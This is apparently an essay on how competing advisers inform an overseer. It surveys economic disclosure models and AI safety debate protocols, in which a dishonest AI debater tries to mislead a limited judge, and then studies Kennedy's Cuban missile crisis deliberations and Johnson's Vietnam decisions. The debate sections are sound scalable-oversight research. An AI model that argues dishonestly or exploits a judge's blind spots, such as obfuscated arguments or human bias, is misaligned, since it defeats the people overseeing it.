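Advisers can often show the overseer evidence, such as a photograph or a set of accounts. In Michael and colleagues' debates about science-fiction stories, debaters could quote the story selectively but could not invent a quotation. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses this kind of advice, where an adviser may withhold evidence but cannot falsify it.

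A sophisticated overseer, who understands what evidence might exist and what the adviser wants, may need only one adviser. For example, a department with figures proving that its plan is cheap would produce them, so if it produces nothing, the overseer can assume that the plan is expensive. A department whose plan is only moderately expensive will then publish its figures so that the overseer doesn't assume the plan costs even more. Eventually, only departments with the most expensive plans have a reason to withhold their figures.

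A naive overseer, who takes evidence at face value, needs an opponent to bring out what one adviser leaves out. Suppose an official must set compensation for a flooded farm. The farmer and the insurer both have the full accounts, which put the loss at £60,000. If the farmer produces only the papers that suggest £80,000, the official would award that. But the insurer would rather pay £60,000, so it produces the rest. If the insurer's selection suggested £40,000, the farmer would do the same. Whichever wrong figure the official is about to choose, one side prefers the right one and can prove it, so he doesn't need to be suspicious of either.

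Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among advisers usually isn't enough to bring out all the relevant information when the overseer is unsophisticated or poorly informed, contrary to the conventional belief they set out to test. Competition can replace the overseer's knowledge and scepticism if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if he is trying to serve their interests. In other settings he needs both competition and scepticism.

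The flooded farm case could go wrong in three ways. If both sides could forge accounts, the official would have two complete stories and no way to choose between them. If the flood had destroyed the accounts, neither side could correct the other, however hard they argued. Eisenhower's advisers were in much the same position over Dien Bien Phu, where George found that they debated vigorously without adequate analysis. The farmer and the insurer might also both want to hide something, for example that they had both neglected a dyke, and then neither would mention it.

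Showing evidence can also have drawbacks for an adviser. Lawyers have to sort and redact documents, for instance, and a company that publishes its finances also informs its rivals. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advisers who each have their own evidence, or none, and for whom revealing or hiding it may have such drawbacks.

Suppose an adviser wants the overseer to believe that a plan will work, and the overseer initially gives it a probability of 0.5. There is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser has a report. Half of such reports are favourable and would raise the probability to 0.8, and half are unfavourable and would lower it to 0.2. He shows the favourable ones and hides the others. If he says nothing, the chance that he is hiding an unfavourable report is two in three, and the chance that he has no report is one in three, so the overseer should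 lower the probability to 0.3. Showing a favourable report therefore gives him a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.5 over staying silent. If showing a report is worth the trouble to him for any gain above 0.2, he will show it.

Suppose a second adviser joins who will establish the truth 70 per cent of the time, whether or not it favours the first. The first adviser, who has a favourable report, expects the overseer's belief to average 0.65 even if he says nothing (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). Showing the report would raise that average by only 0.15, so he keeps it to himself. The overseer is still better off in this example because the second adviser is so well informed. But Kartik and colleagues proved that an extra adviser can leave the overseer worse off overall, even if the two advisers have opposing biases.

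When advisers face a penalty for hiding evidence, the effect is reversed. Each adviser reveals more when there are others, because the overseer is likely to learn the truth from them anyway, and an extra adviser always helps. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. An overseer who wants candour should therefore consider penalties for concealment before adding more advisers.

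The same paper complicates George's advice to even out the advisers' resources. An overseer with only one adviser benefits if that adviser can present evidence more easily or is more likely to have some. With several advisers, either change can leave the overseer worse off, because the others may respond by revealing less.

### Paying people to look

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how an employer can motivate people to search for evidence when he cannot observe their effort and can tie their pay only to the decision. Suppose there may be evidence for changing a policy in either of two directions, and a separate search for each kind has a 50 per cent chance of finding some. If only one search succeeds, the employer moves policy in the direction that evidence supports. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and he keeps the existing policy, as he does when neither succeeds.

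If an employer pays a single investigator only when the policy changes, the investigator has a 50 per cent chance of payment from searching one side. Committing to search both sides earns him nothing more, because he is paid only if exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is also 50 per cent. If he can search one side first, he will stop as soon as he finds something, because a second discovery would lose him his payment. But that is when the employer most needs him to search the other side.

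With two advocates, the employer can make each one's payment conditional on policy moving in that advocate's direction. An advocate who searches then has a 25 per cent chance of payment, and one who does not search has none. If the reward is large enough, both will search. But an advocate who finds evidence against his own cause has an incentive to hide it, so the employer may learn of it only if the other advocate finds it too.

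This gives an executive a reason to prefer advocates to a central staff of neutral analysts. That reason is weaker in a government than in the model, because a president can also reward a careful report that changes nothing, and officials who care about their reputation may keep searching after they find the evidence they wanted.

### Deciding whom to believe

Often an overseer has only an adviser's recommendation, and can neither inspect the evidence nor judge what the adviser's silence means. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modelled this situation in a 1998 book about voters. Lupia (2004) describes the basic model in slides titled *The Democratic Dilemma*. A speaker says that an option is better or worse than the alternative, and may be lying. The listener is unsure whether the speaker knows the answer and whether the two of them want the same outcome.

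In the informative equilibrium, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if he shares the listener's interests and lies otherwise. The listener can be persuaded only if he thinks it more likely than not that they have common interests, and sees some chance that the speaker knows the answer. If the speaker certainly knows it and the listener has no prior leaning, the speaker's statement is right exactly as often as their interests agree, so at 50 per cent it is no more accurate than a coin toss. A listener who already thinks X is 70 per cent likely to be better should change his mind on hearing "worse" only if the chance of common interests exceeds 70 per cent.

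Persuasion helps a listener only if he judges the speaker correctly. Someone who wrongly believes that a lobbyist shares his interests can be persuaded into a mistake. But outside forces can make up for a lack of common interests. Lupia lists a chance that somebody will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and a visible cost of speaking. A speaker whose goals oppose the listener's may still tell the truth if he expects to lose more by being caught than he would gain by deceiving. A debate opponent can do some of this verification, provided the overseer can tell a sound correction from a false one.

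Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser called heads or tails, and hidden die rolls determined what he knew and whether he gained from the listener's success or failure. In some trials the experimenters added verification or penalties for lying. Lupia concludes from these and other experiments that people can choose competently without knowing the details. He also studied a California election with five competing insurance initiatives and more than $80 million of spending, to see whether poorly informed voters could use endorsements to vote the way well-informed voters did.

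### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The economists' overseer either knows his advisers' biases or sees evidence they cannot fake. Irving and colleagues considered a judge who cannot follow the full argument because it is far too long. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what is feasible. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure and asked which questions it could settle with help.

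If one adviser gives the judge a proof, the judge can settle the problems in a class called NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is short and quick to check, even if it is very hard to find. For example, drawing up a school timetable without clashes may take a long time, but anyone can check a finished one.

If a second adviser can reply, the judge can handle more complicated questions. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob answers with *y*, and the judge applies his procedure *H* to the question *q* and both statements. Alice can force a win if there exists an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge rules in her favour, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve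 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers, and a small case shows how the method works. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice falsely says there are seven. She must split her count between 0–7 and 8–15, and she claims four and three. The four is right, so Bob challenges the three. She then claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob challenges the two. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and he challenges the second claim. Alice must then name that prime, and she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

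The judge checked that Alice's figures added up at each stage and tested whether one number was prime, but he never counted the primes himself. If Alice had said six and divided it correctly, Bob would have lost the last check whichever part he challenged. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below 2<sup>300</sup>, a number with 91 digits, would take 300 rounds.

An opposing adviser helps the judge by finding the error. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who has no such adviser and must check a conference schedule for conflicts herself. If only one requirement is violated and she checks one at random, her chance of finding the violation is one divided by the number of requirements. With 200 requirements, she would have to check 190 to have a 95 per cent chance. An opponent who knows where the conflict is can name it, so that she has to check only that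 requirement.

In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a single adviser can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, if the judge asks randomly chosen questions over many rounds. But his method converts the whole problem into algebra, and nobody can do this to a person's judgement that a summary is misleading. Debate avoids this conversion because it only requires a judge who can settle the last step.

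The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies, and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worry that a person may reject a correct final step because it conflicts with what they already believe. Also, not every argument has a single faulty step. A forecast may rest on ten weak pieces of evidence, and discrediting one does not show that the forecast is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which builds a formal model of such debates, notes that only a small number of problems are naturally two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

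### An honest debater with limited computing power

To win the argument about primes, an honest Alice has to know the right counts. Counting the primes below 2<sup>300</sup> would take her about 2<sup>150</sup> steps by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, which is more than any computer could perform. To solve this problem, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, sought rules that would let honest debaters win with realistic computing power, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and leave the judge little to do.

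In their simplest protocol, debater A says that a computer program will output 1, and debater B says that it will not. A states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the run. B then picks the half in which he thinks A has made a mistake, A states the contents at the middle of that half, and they continue until only two consecutive states remain. The judge checks whether a single step of the program leads from the first to the second. For a program that runs for a million steps, this takes about 20 halvings. Honest debaters have to run the program, but they do not need to explore every argument that anyone might make.

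In this version the judge still has to check that each of the 20 or so states is valid. Someone who gets each check right 95 per cent of the time would get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time. The paper's main protocols need only a constant number of human judgements, however long the program runs, and allow those judgements to be somewhat random, as human ones are. Honest debaters need time proportional to *T* log *T*, only moderately more than solving the problem directly, and they win with significantly higher probability than dishonest ones.

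The side with the correct answer has the better chance of winning even with limited computing power, so developers have some reason to hope that debaters trained by competing will learn to be honest. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that a winning honest strategy exists, but a training run may still fail to find it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits (ones and zeros): 20 to identify the gate Bob means, one for the value Alice gave it and two for its inputs. The judge can ignore the rest of Alice's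 account, which may be a million bits long in full.

They proved that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length. The judge cannot do much better, because an answer that depends on all *n* input bits requires reading at least about log *n* bits. The model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the result limits the judge's time but not the honest debater's.

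Both papers mostly set aside human error. Zhang and colleagues point out that such analyses treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct, so the protocol cannot detect a mistaken judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list systematic human bias as an open problem, since a debater could steer the dispute towards a question that people usually get wrong. They also leave open the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can feasibly locate. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, tries to address this problem.

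### The conditions that the models share

In most of these models, a second adviser helps because he has a reason to correct the first one's errors, so the two have to disagree on the issue. But Kartik and colleagues found that when advisers lose something by hiding evidence, an extra adviser helps even if he shares the first one's bias, because he brings his own evidence and makes the first adviser more forthcoming. When advisers lose nothing by hiding evidence, two military services that both want a larger operation may argue at length without either raising the objection that matters. Advisers who oppose each other don't have to oppose the overseer, and Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that the overseer is better off if their views are not far from his own.

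At least one adviser must also know the truth or be able to find it out. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the experts already know it; in Dewatripont and Tirole's, the advocates can search for it; and in doubly-efficient debate, the honest side has time to compute it. But none of Kennedy's advisers could find out how Khrushchev would respond in Berlin.

The overseer must be able to get something right without the advisers' help. He might judge how biased an adviser is, read a document that nobody could have forged, or check the last step of a calculation. Otherwise, good and bad arguments may look the same to him, and more debate will not fix this. This condition is also the hardest for him to verify, because an overseer who misjudges an adviser's bias or gets the last step wrong will usually feel as sure as one who is right.

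Finally, advisers need a chance to reply, and the overseer has to respond as they expect. Rebuttal allows Krishna and Morgan's experts to reveal everything, and Alice's false count stands if the debate stops after one round. If a judge rewards fluency more than finding an error, debaters who want to win will work on their fluency.

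## Did argument among advisers help in the Cuban missile crisis?

Argument among his advisers probably helped President Kennedy in October 1962, mainly by giving him an alternative to an air strike before he had committed to one. It could not give him facts that none of his advisers had. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, he privately made a concession that most of them opposed. Early studies relied on participants' memoirs and interviews, which historians can now check against declassified notes and Kennedy's secret tapes of many meetings.

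### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 Kennedy approved the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Many of the men who later advised him in the missile crisis took part in that decision. The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, lists three of the plan's assumptions: that obsolete bombers could knock out Fidel Castro's air force, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead, and that Castro could not put down uprisings supporting the brigade. All three were wrong, and none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's planners about them.

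Several people had doubts about the plan, but the group hardly discussed those doubts. Arthur Schlesinger set out his objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and to Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, then kept quiet in the meetings. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him that the president had made up his mind. Rusk did not pass on the objections of three other officials. The president probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and did not ask whether others shared it. When he went round the table for votes, he did not call on Schlesinger.

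Janis called this "groupthink": members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. He thought this happened unintentionally, because members had absorbed the group's norms, and he distinguished it from staying silent for fear of punishment. The Bay of Pigs fits his definition only partly. Schlesinger knew he was holding back and later reproached himself for it, and Robert Kennedy's warning was open pressure. Alexander George made the simpler point that the agency promoting the plan was also the main judge of its chances, which explains much of the failure without a theory of close-knit groups.

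Kennedy had also cut the staff of the National Security Council. In *Minutes of History*, the sociologist David Gibson (2022) writes that the smaller council was arguably a liability before the landing. In 1962 Kennedy used the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, which brought in extra advisers as needed. In their review of Gibson's earlier book about ExComm's meetings, Steyer and Laroche (2013) report that the committee was meant to avoid relying uncritically on experts, conforming to the president's opinion and letting domestic politics cloud its judgement.

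Kennedy's advisers were already treating experts differently on the first day of the crisis. In the University of Virginia Press transcript, Marshall Carter of the CIA says that the missiles in the photographs match a known Soviet type. Bundy replies that everyone has accepted the specifications of that type for years, and adds, "But I don't know how we know." McNamara then says that he called in his own experts and tried to prove that these were not medium-range missiles, but failed.

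### From air strike to blockade

On the morning of 16 October, CIA experts showed President Kennedy and his advisers the photographs. Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled in *Thirteen Days* that the site looked to him like a field cleared for a farm, and that he had to take the experts' word that it was a missile base. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, the president stressed that the missiles had to be taken out. That evening he listed three options: bombing only the missiles, bombing aircraft and air defences as well, and invading. McNamara described a blockade but said it had "some major defects", and the group soon went back to discussing air strikes.

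McNamara also made a suggestion that shaped the following days. He said nobody had properly considered the consequences of the proposed actions, and asked what kind of world they would live in after the first 50 to 100 bombing flights. He wanted the State and Defense departments to write down the alternatives and their probable consequences that night, and to give both views if they disagreed.

The advisers had time to argue because the Soviets did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, and because the air force needed until Saturday 20 October to prepare a strike. To keep the secret, Kennedy stuck to his public schedule, which included a lunch for the crown prince of Libya and a campaign trip to Connecticut. Bundy suggested moving the meetings to the State Department because, with more intense meetings at the White House, "The cover will grow awfully thin." The reason he gives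 on the tape is secrecy, although later accounts often describe Kennedy's absences as a technique for getting his advisers to speak freely. The absences may also have had that effect.

Several advisers changed their minds over these days. The early positions in this table come from the tape of 16 October and from *Theodore Sorensen's memorandum*, which lists who favoured what by 18 October. The later ones come from notes and minutes of the meetings on 19 and 20 October.

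| Adviser | 16–18 October | 19–20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense | Wide air strike, with blockade probably his second choice | Blockade |
| Dean Rusk, Secretary of State | Limited air strike | Blockade |
| Robert Kennedy, Attorney General | Raised the case for going all the way to war | Blockade first, then a strike if needed |
| General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Wide air strike | Air strike |
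| Dean Acheson, former Secretary of State | Limited air strike, then wide | Air strike |
| Llewellyn Thompson, adviser on the Soviet Union | Blockade | Blockade, then a strike after a warning |

One reason for the shift was that America's allies would probably react badly to a strike. Kennedy kept asking about this on 18 October. At nine the next morning, Taylor told the other chiefs that the president was leaning toward a blockade combined with political action, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. So Kennedy was leaning that way before his advisers exchanged their formal papers.

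Kennedy also heard the case against a blockade in person. On the morning of October 19, before flying to Ohio, he met his military leaders in secret (Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001, *Friday, October 19, 1962*). General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force called a blockade too weak and said that refusing to invade would encourage the Soviets to move on Berlin, according to *LeMay and Kennedy argue over Cuban missile crisis*.

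After President Kennedy left, his advisers reopened the question. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, took the notes published as Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Bundy said that he had spoken to the president that morning and now favoured a strike, because a blockade would not remove the missiles. Robert Kennedy replied that he had spoken to the president too, and argued against a surprise attack. Nobody else in the room could check what the president had told either of them. In George's system, the national security adviser is the custodian who evens out advantages like this, but Bundy held that job while leading one of the sides.

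Rusk said the group's duty was to give the president fully worked-out alternatives, and it split into two teams. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department led the team drafting the blockade plan. Bundy led the air strike team, which included Acheson, Taylor and Douglas Dillon, the Treasury Secretary. John McCone, the CIA's director, favoured a strike but declined to join Bundy's team because of his intelligence duties. Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, joined the blockade team and later visited the other one, possibly to act as devil's advocate. Robert Kennedy told him, half humorously, "Remember now, you're working for me."

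At four o'clock the teams met to criticise each other's plans. They spent about two hours on the blockade, which was nearer completion, and little more than half an hour on the air strike. Some criticisms of the blockade led to changes. Thompson, for example, pointed out that the navy should wait 24 hours after the announcement before enforcing it, so that Moscow could send instructions to its ships' captains. This is the clearest evidence that the exchange of papers improved a plan. But the shorter discussion of the air strike gave its supporters less chance to repair its faults.

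The lawyers had also helped to make the blockade less warlike that morning. The Office of the Historian's *Standing Committee Paper, undated* appears to contain an earlier version of the plan, in which Congress would declare war before the blockade began. Katzenbach thought a declaration unnecessary, and Meeker thought it would weaken the American position. The blockade's minimum aim in that paper was to keep further offensive weapons out of Cuba, which would not remove the missiles already there.

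Accounts of the crisis commonly say that the president asked Robert Kennedy and Sorensen to question everyone's assumptions. Even if he did, both men also argued for a course of action. On 19 October Robert Kennedy argued for leaving the Soviets room to pull back, and by the end of the day he firmly favoured a blockade. Sorensen drafted a speech announcing a blockade and defended it in front of the president the next day. Their questions may still have been useful, but neither man was neutral, and everybody knew that Robert Kennedy was the president's brother.

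When President Kennedy received both papers on 20 October, McNamara presented the blockade's disadvantages along with its advantages. According to the JFK Library minutes, he said a blockade would take a long time to remove the missiles, cause serious political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weaker. He also warned that the Joint Chiefs' plan involved 800 bombing flights and would kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. The president chose the blockade and kept the air strike in reserve.

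### Correcting the memoirs

The tapes do the most damage to Robert Kennedy's reputation as a steady voice for restraint. In *Thirteen Days* he recalls passing the president a note during the talk of air strikes, saying that he now knew how the Japanese leader Tojo felt while planning Pearl Harbor. But on the evening of 16 October, he asked whether they should "get into it, and get it over with, and take our losses". He also wondered about finding a pretext for war, and mentioned the *Maine*, an American warship whose sinking helped start the war with Spain in 1898. Gibson concludes that Robert Kennedy later exaggerated his importance as a moderate. He did change his mind, which may reflect better on him and on the discussions than steady restraint would have.

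The written records have weaknesses too. Kennedy's recorder was in the White House Cabinet Room and the advisers exchanged papers elsewhere, so historians depend on Meeker's notes for that exchange. Gibson compared recordings of four National Security Council meetings with the notes and minutes of those meetings, and found that every note-taker shortened, reworded and tidied what speakers had said, which removed some disagreements. The minutes of 20 October may therefore make Kennedy's advisers sound more orderly than they were.

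### Consequences that nobody followed up

On the morning of 19 October, Taylor said choosing a blockade meant giving up the air strike, because the missiles would be operational within days. By late afternoon, McNamara and others were saying that a strike could follow if the blockade failed. In Meeker's notes, nobody explains why Taylor's objection no longer applied. Treating the strike as a second step made the blockade much easier to accept, but it also meant the Americans might later have to attack missiles that were ready to fire.

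Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, argues that Kennedy's choice of the blockade depended on keeping one danger out of the conversation, which was that the blockade might end with an attack on working missiles. In his account, the participants tested each option by telling stories about what would follow, and every option seemed to end badly. The blockade became acceptable when they stopped describing that attack as its outcome.

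Nobody had to plan this. Gibson lists five ways in which it happened:

- People left the danger out.
- They began to mention it and held back.
- They described it too vaguely for it to register.
- Others did not respond when someone raised it.
- Someone cut off a line of thought that was heading towards it.

For his book he selected about five hours from more than twenty hours of tape and transcribed them again, paying attention to interruptions and overlapping speech.

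His evidence on how the talk worked seems strong, but "suppression" overstates what Kennedy missed. According to the minutes of 20 October, Dillon warned that a blockade would make the later military task much harder and create a great danger that the Cubans would launch the missiles. McCone warned of the same danger if the crisis dragged on. Kennedy heard the objection before he chose, but the minutes record no sustained attempt to answer it, such as working out how many missiles would be ready after a week and what an attack on them would involve.

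Janis thought the ExComm had avoided groupthink. He credited it with staying open to dissent, setting rank aside and examining the options and their consequences systematically. Gibson agrees that its members tried to have an open discussion in which status counted for little. But he found no systematic analysis of every option, and he found that people often retold the same stories as if for the first time. Janis had worked from memoirs and interviews, where the repetition would be easy to miss.

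Gibson also found that once the blockade had begun, the committee did not know what it was for. The blockade would not remove the missiles, so Kennedy's advisers had no clear way to decide which ships to stop. Kennedy let several through. In *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions*, Gibson (2012) attributes the decision not to intercept one Soviet tanker more to indecision than to caution. The ship kept moving while the committee talked, and it got past because they had not decided what to do. Others have seen Kennedy's decision to let ships through as deliberate restraint.

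Steyer and Laroche point out the awkward implication that this restricted discussion had good results. If Kennedy's advisers had fully examined attacking the missiles later, once they were working, they might have gone back to an immediate strike, which could have been much worse. An overseer cannot make this a rule, because he cannot know beforehand which neglected consequences will turn out not to matter.

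### The missile trade

At first Kennedy seems to have forgotten that the United States had its own missiles close to the Soviet Union. On 16 October he said that the Soviet move was as if America had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous. "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy replied. Kennedy said that had been five years ago, and his advisers did not correct this second mistake. The editors of the transcript note that the United States had offered the missiles to its allies in 1957 but deployed them in Turkey and Italy only in 1961 and 1962.

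The idea of trading the two sets of missiles came up early. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, weighed it in handwritten notes on 18 October, according to the National Security Archive. McNamara said the next day that the United States would have to give up at least its missiles in Turkey and Italy. On 20 October Kennedy agreed that he would have to acknowledge a willingness to remove them at an appropriate time.

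On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested in a private letter that an American promise not to invade Cuba would remove the need for Soviet military specialists there. In a public letter the next day, he also demanded that the United States withdraw its missiles from Turkey. That day a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed trading away the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy thought the trade would be better than attacking Cuba, especially if the Turks took the initiative.

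Thompson, Sorensen and Robert Kennedy suggested answering the first letter and ignoring the second. President Kennedy was unsure that this would work but eventually agreed. In Gibson's analysis, his advisers worked to exclude him from the decision he was about to make. They seldom contradicted him openly, but they avoided answering his objection that Khrushchev would insist on the terms he had stated publicly. The advisers were neither timid nor uniform in their views, yet their argument did not resolve their disagreement with the president.

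President Kennedy then settled the matter in a smaller circle. Robert Kennedy delivered the reply to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Welch and Blight (1987) note in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the full ExComm did not choose him as the messenger. "We talked alone," Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. On the president's instructions, Robert Kennedy told him that there could be no formal deal over Turkey, but that the missiles there would be gone in four or five months. Robert Kennedy then crossed the passage about the missiles out of his written report to Rusk. The next morning Khrushchev accepted the American terms.

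For years the public account of the crisis left out this assurance. Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime minister at the time, wrote in his introduction to *Thirteen Days* that Kennedy had refused to bargain at the expense of America's allies. Anyone who learned crisis management from that account would have concluded that firmness alone had worked.

Destler thought open debate made it harder to overrule advisers to their faces, and Kennedy avoided doing so by settling the matter privately. He accepted their public reply and added the concession most of them had argued against. A larger group might well have leaked it. But the secrecy also kept opponents of the trade from examining the promise before his brother made it.

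### What none of the advisers knew

At the meeting of 20 October, McNamara said there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. Soviet sources later revealed there were more than 40,000. The Soviet forces also had close to a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, and some could have struck an invading army. Kennedy's advisers argued for days about attacking Cuba without knowing this. Warheads for the longer-range missiles had also arrived, but McCone could not confirm it.

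Dividing the advisers into two teams could not have corrected these mistakes, because neither team had better information than the other. Supporters and opponents of a strike could both accept the figure for Soviet personnel, so neither side had a reason to challenge it. An outsider might have asked how the CIA had counted the troops. More reconnaissance might also have helped, but the advisers already knew their information was incomplete. When Paul Nitze of the Defense Department asked on 19 October whether they had found everything, McCone said no, and his notes add "maybe 30%—or double or triple".

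Argument could still give some protection against dangers that nobody had identified. McNamara did not know about the tactical weapons, which were the strongest reason for caution, but he had other sound reasons. He expected a strike to provoke an uprising, draw in American troops and cause Washington to lose control of events. He estimated the invasion force at between 90,000 and more than 150,000 men.

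People elsewhere in the government could have corrected some of the advisers' mistakes. On 16 October Carter told Kennedy that intelligence analysts had not expected missiles in Cuba partly because missiles there would not improve the Soviet strategic position. The transcript's editors point out that the analysts unanimously believed the missiles would improve it. Those analysts were not in the room to correct him. McNamara also thought that the missiles made no strategic difference, while the Joint Chiefs thought that they made a substantial one.

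### Other explanations for the outcome

Kennedy's own caution may explain the outcome as much as the arguments he heard. Even when he favoured bombing, he preferred the smaller strike that the Joint Chiefs disliked, and said, "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one." On 27 October he was more willing than most of his advisers to accept a missile trade. A president who wanted a war could have found respectable support for one in the same discussions. But caution does not fully explain the first week, because on 16 October Kennedy was planning an air strike. His advisers gave him a workable alternative, and the days of secrecy gave several of them time to accept it.

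The result also depended on what Khrushchev chose to do with the time the blockade gave him. If his ships had tried to break through, the Americans would have had to use force against them, as noted in the undated blockade paper. On 24 October the ships began to turn back. U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, then publicly asked Khrushchev to keep them away from the blockade line, which let him comply without seeming to give in to Kennedy.

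Luck also mattered. On 27 October another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia without starting a war. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles, had put his forces on high alert and sent the order uncoded so that the Soviets could read it. McNamara learned of this only at a conference in 1987. No arrangement of advisers in Washington would have caught a signal that a commander sent on his own initiative.

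One case cannot separate these causes, so studies across many crises matter. At most, the records show that argument gave Kennedy a better set of options and improved the blockade plan. They do not show that the exchange of papers on 19 October determined his choice, since he was already leaning towards a blockade that morning.

Acheson, who attended some of the meetings, later complained that they were repetitive and leaderless, and credited the outcome to dumb luck. The tapes confirm the repetition, but in Gibson's account, going over the options repeatedly led the group to accept the blockade, which had first looked as bad as the rest. Acheson's complaint about leadership was stronger, though a better chairman might have questioned one of his own claims. On 19 October he told the group that the missiles were in the hands of a madman, to whom the usual restraints on the Soviets would not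 apply. George Ball had said three days earlier that they must regard the missiles as Soviet, not Cuban, but Meeker's notes don't record anyone raising this with Acheson.

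## Why did dissent fail to change the Vietnam decisions?

In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson committed the United States to a ground war in Vietnam after hearing George Ball argue that it could not be won. Ball was the second-ranking official in the State Department and had been making this case since the previous October. He may have delayed some steps towards the war, but he prevented none of the major ones. His dissent failed partly because of how Johnson's advisers handled it, and partly because Johnson and nearly all of those advisers thought losing South Vietnam would be worse than fighting for it.

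When Ball began, the United States had about 23,000 military personnel in South Vietnam, helping its government fight the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy still held the posts they had held under Kennedy.

### A memorandum that reached Johnson late

Ball wrote his first long dissent at home. In a 1971 interview in the ADST oral history archive, he recalled getting up at three or four in the morning for about two weeks to dictate it, because he could not work on it in his office or use his staff. In the memorandum, which was about 75 pages long, he challenged every assumption behind American policy and set out a plan for disengaging. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he considered four options: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing North Vietnam, and working for a political settlement.

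On 5 October 1964 Ball sent copies to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy. He remembered McNamara as "absolutely horrified" that anyone would put such things on paper, and the other two as more tolerant. They met on two Saturday afternoons to discuss it. Formal discussion began only on 7 November, in a National Security Council working group that was preparing options for Johnson.

Ball did not give Johnson a copy of the memorandum because, he said, he did not want to distract him during the election campaign. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, later wrote that Johnson had asked Ball for the memorandum at a meeting on 3 October. But neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book shows a meeting that day, and Ball remembered starting it in September because he was worried about the war.

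Ball gave two accounts of when Johnson read the memorandum. In 1971 he said that he gave a copy to Bill Moyers, one of Johnson's aides, around the beginning of January 1965, and that Johnson read it twice. He told the broadcaster WGBH that he waited until after the escalation began to show it to Johnson, who then asked, "Why haven't I seen it before?" The bombing of North Vietnam began in February. In both accounts, Johnson read the memorandum about three months or more after his senior advisers did, when they had already given him their options.

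Nobody seems to have hidden Ball's memo from Johnson. Ball told WGBH that his three colleagues would have passed it on if he had asked. He made it a rule never to send Johnson anything without showing it to them, because he thought private dealings with the president were unfair. The rule gave his opponents time to prepare their replies, and it could stop a proposal altogether. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Interview II* (1971), the interviewer asks Ball about his plan for a six-power peace conference, written during a pause in the bombing at the end of 1965. Rusk had marked it "Not sent". Ball could not remember the details, but supposed that Rusk had opposed it so strongly that they decided not to bother the president.

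### How withdrawal dropped off the list

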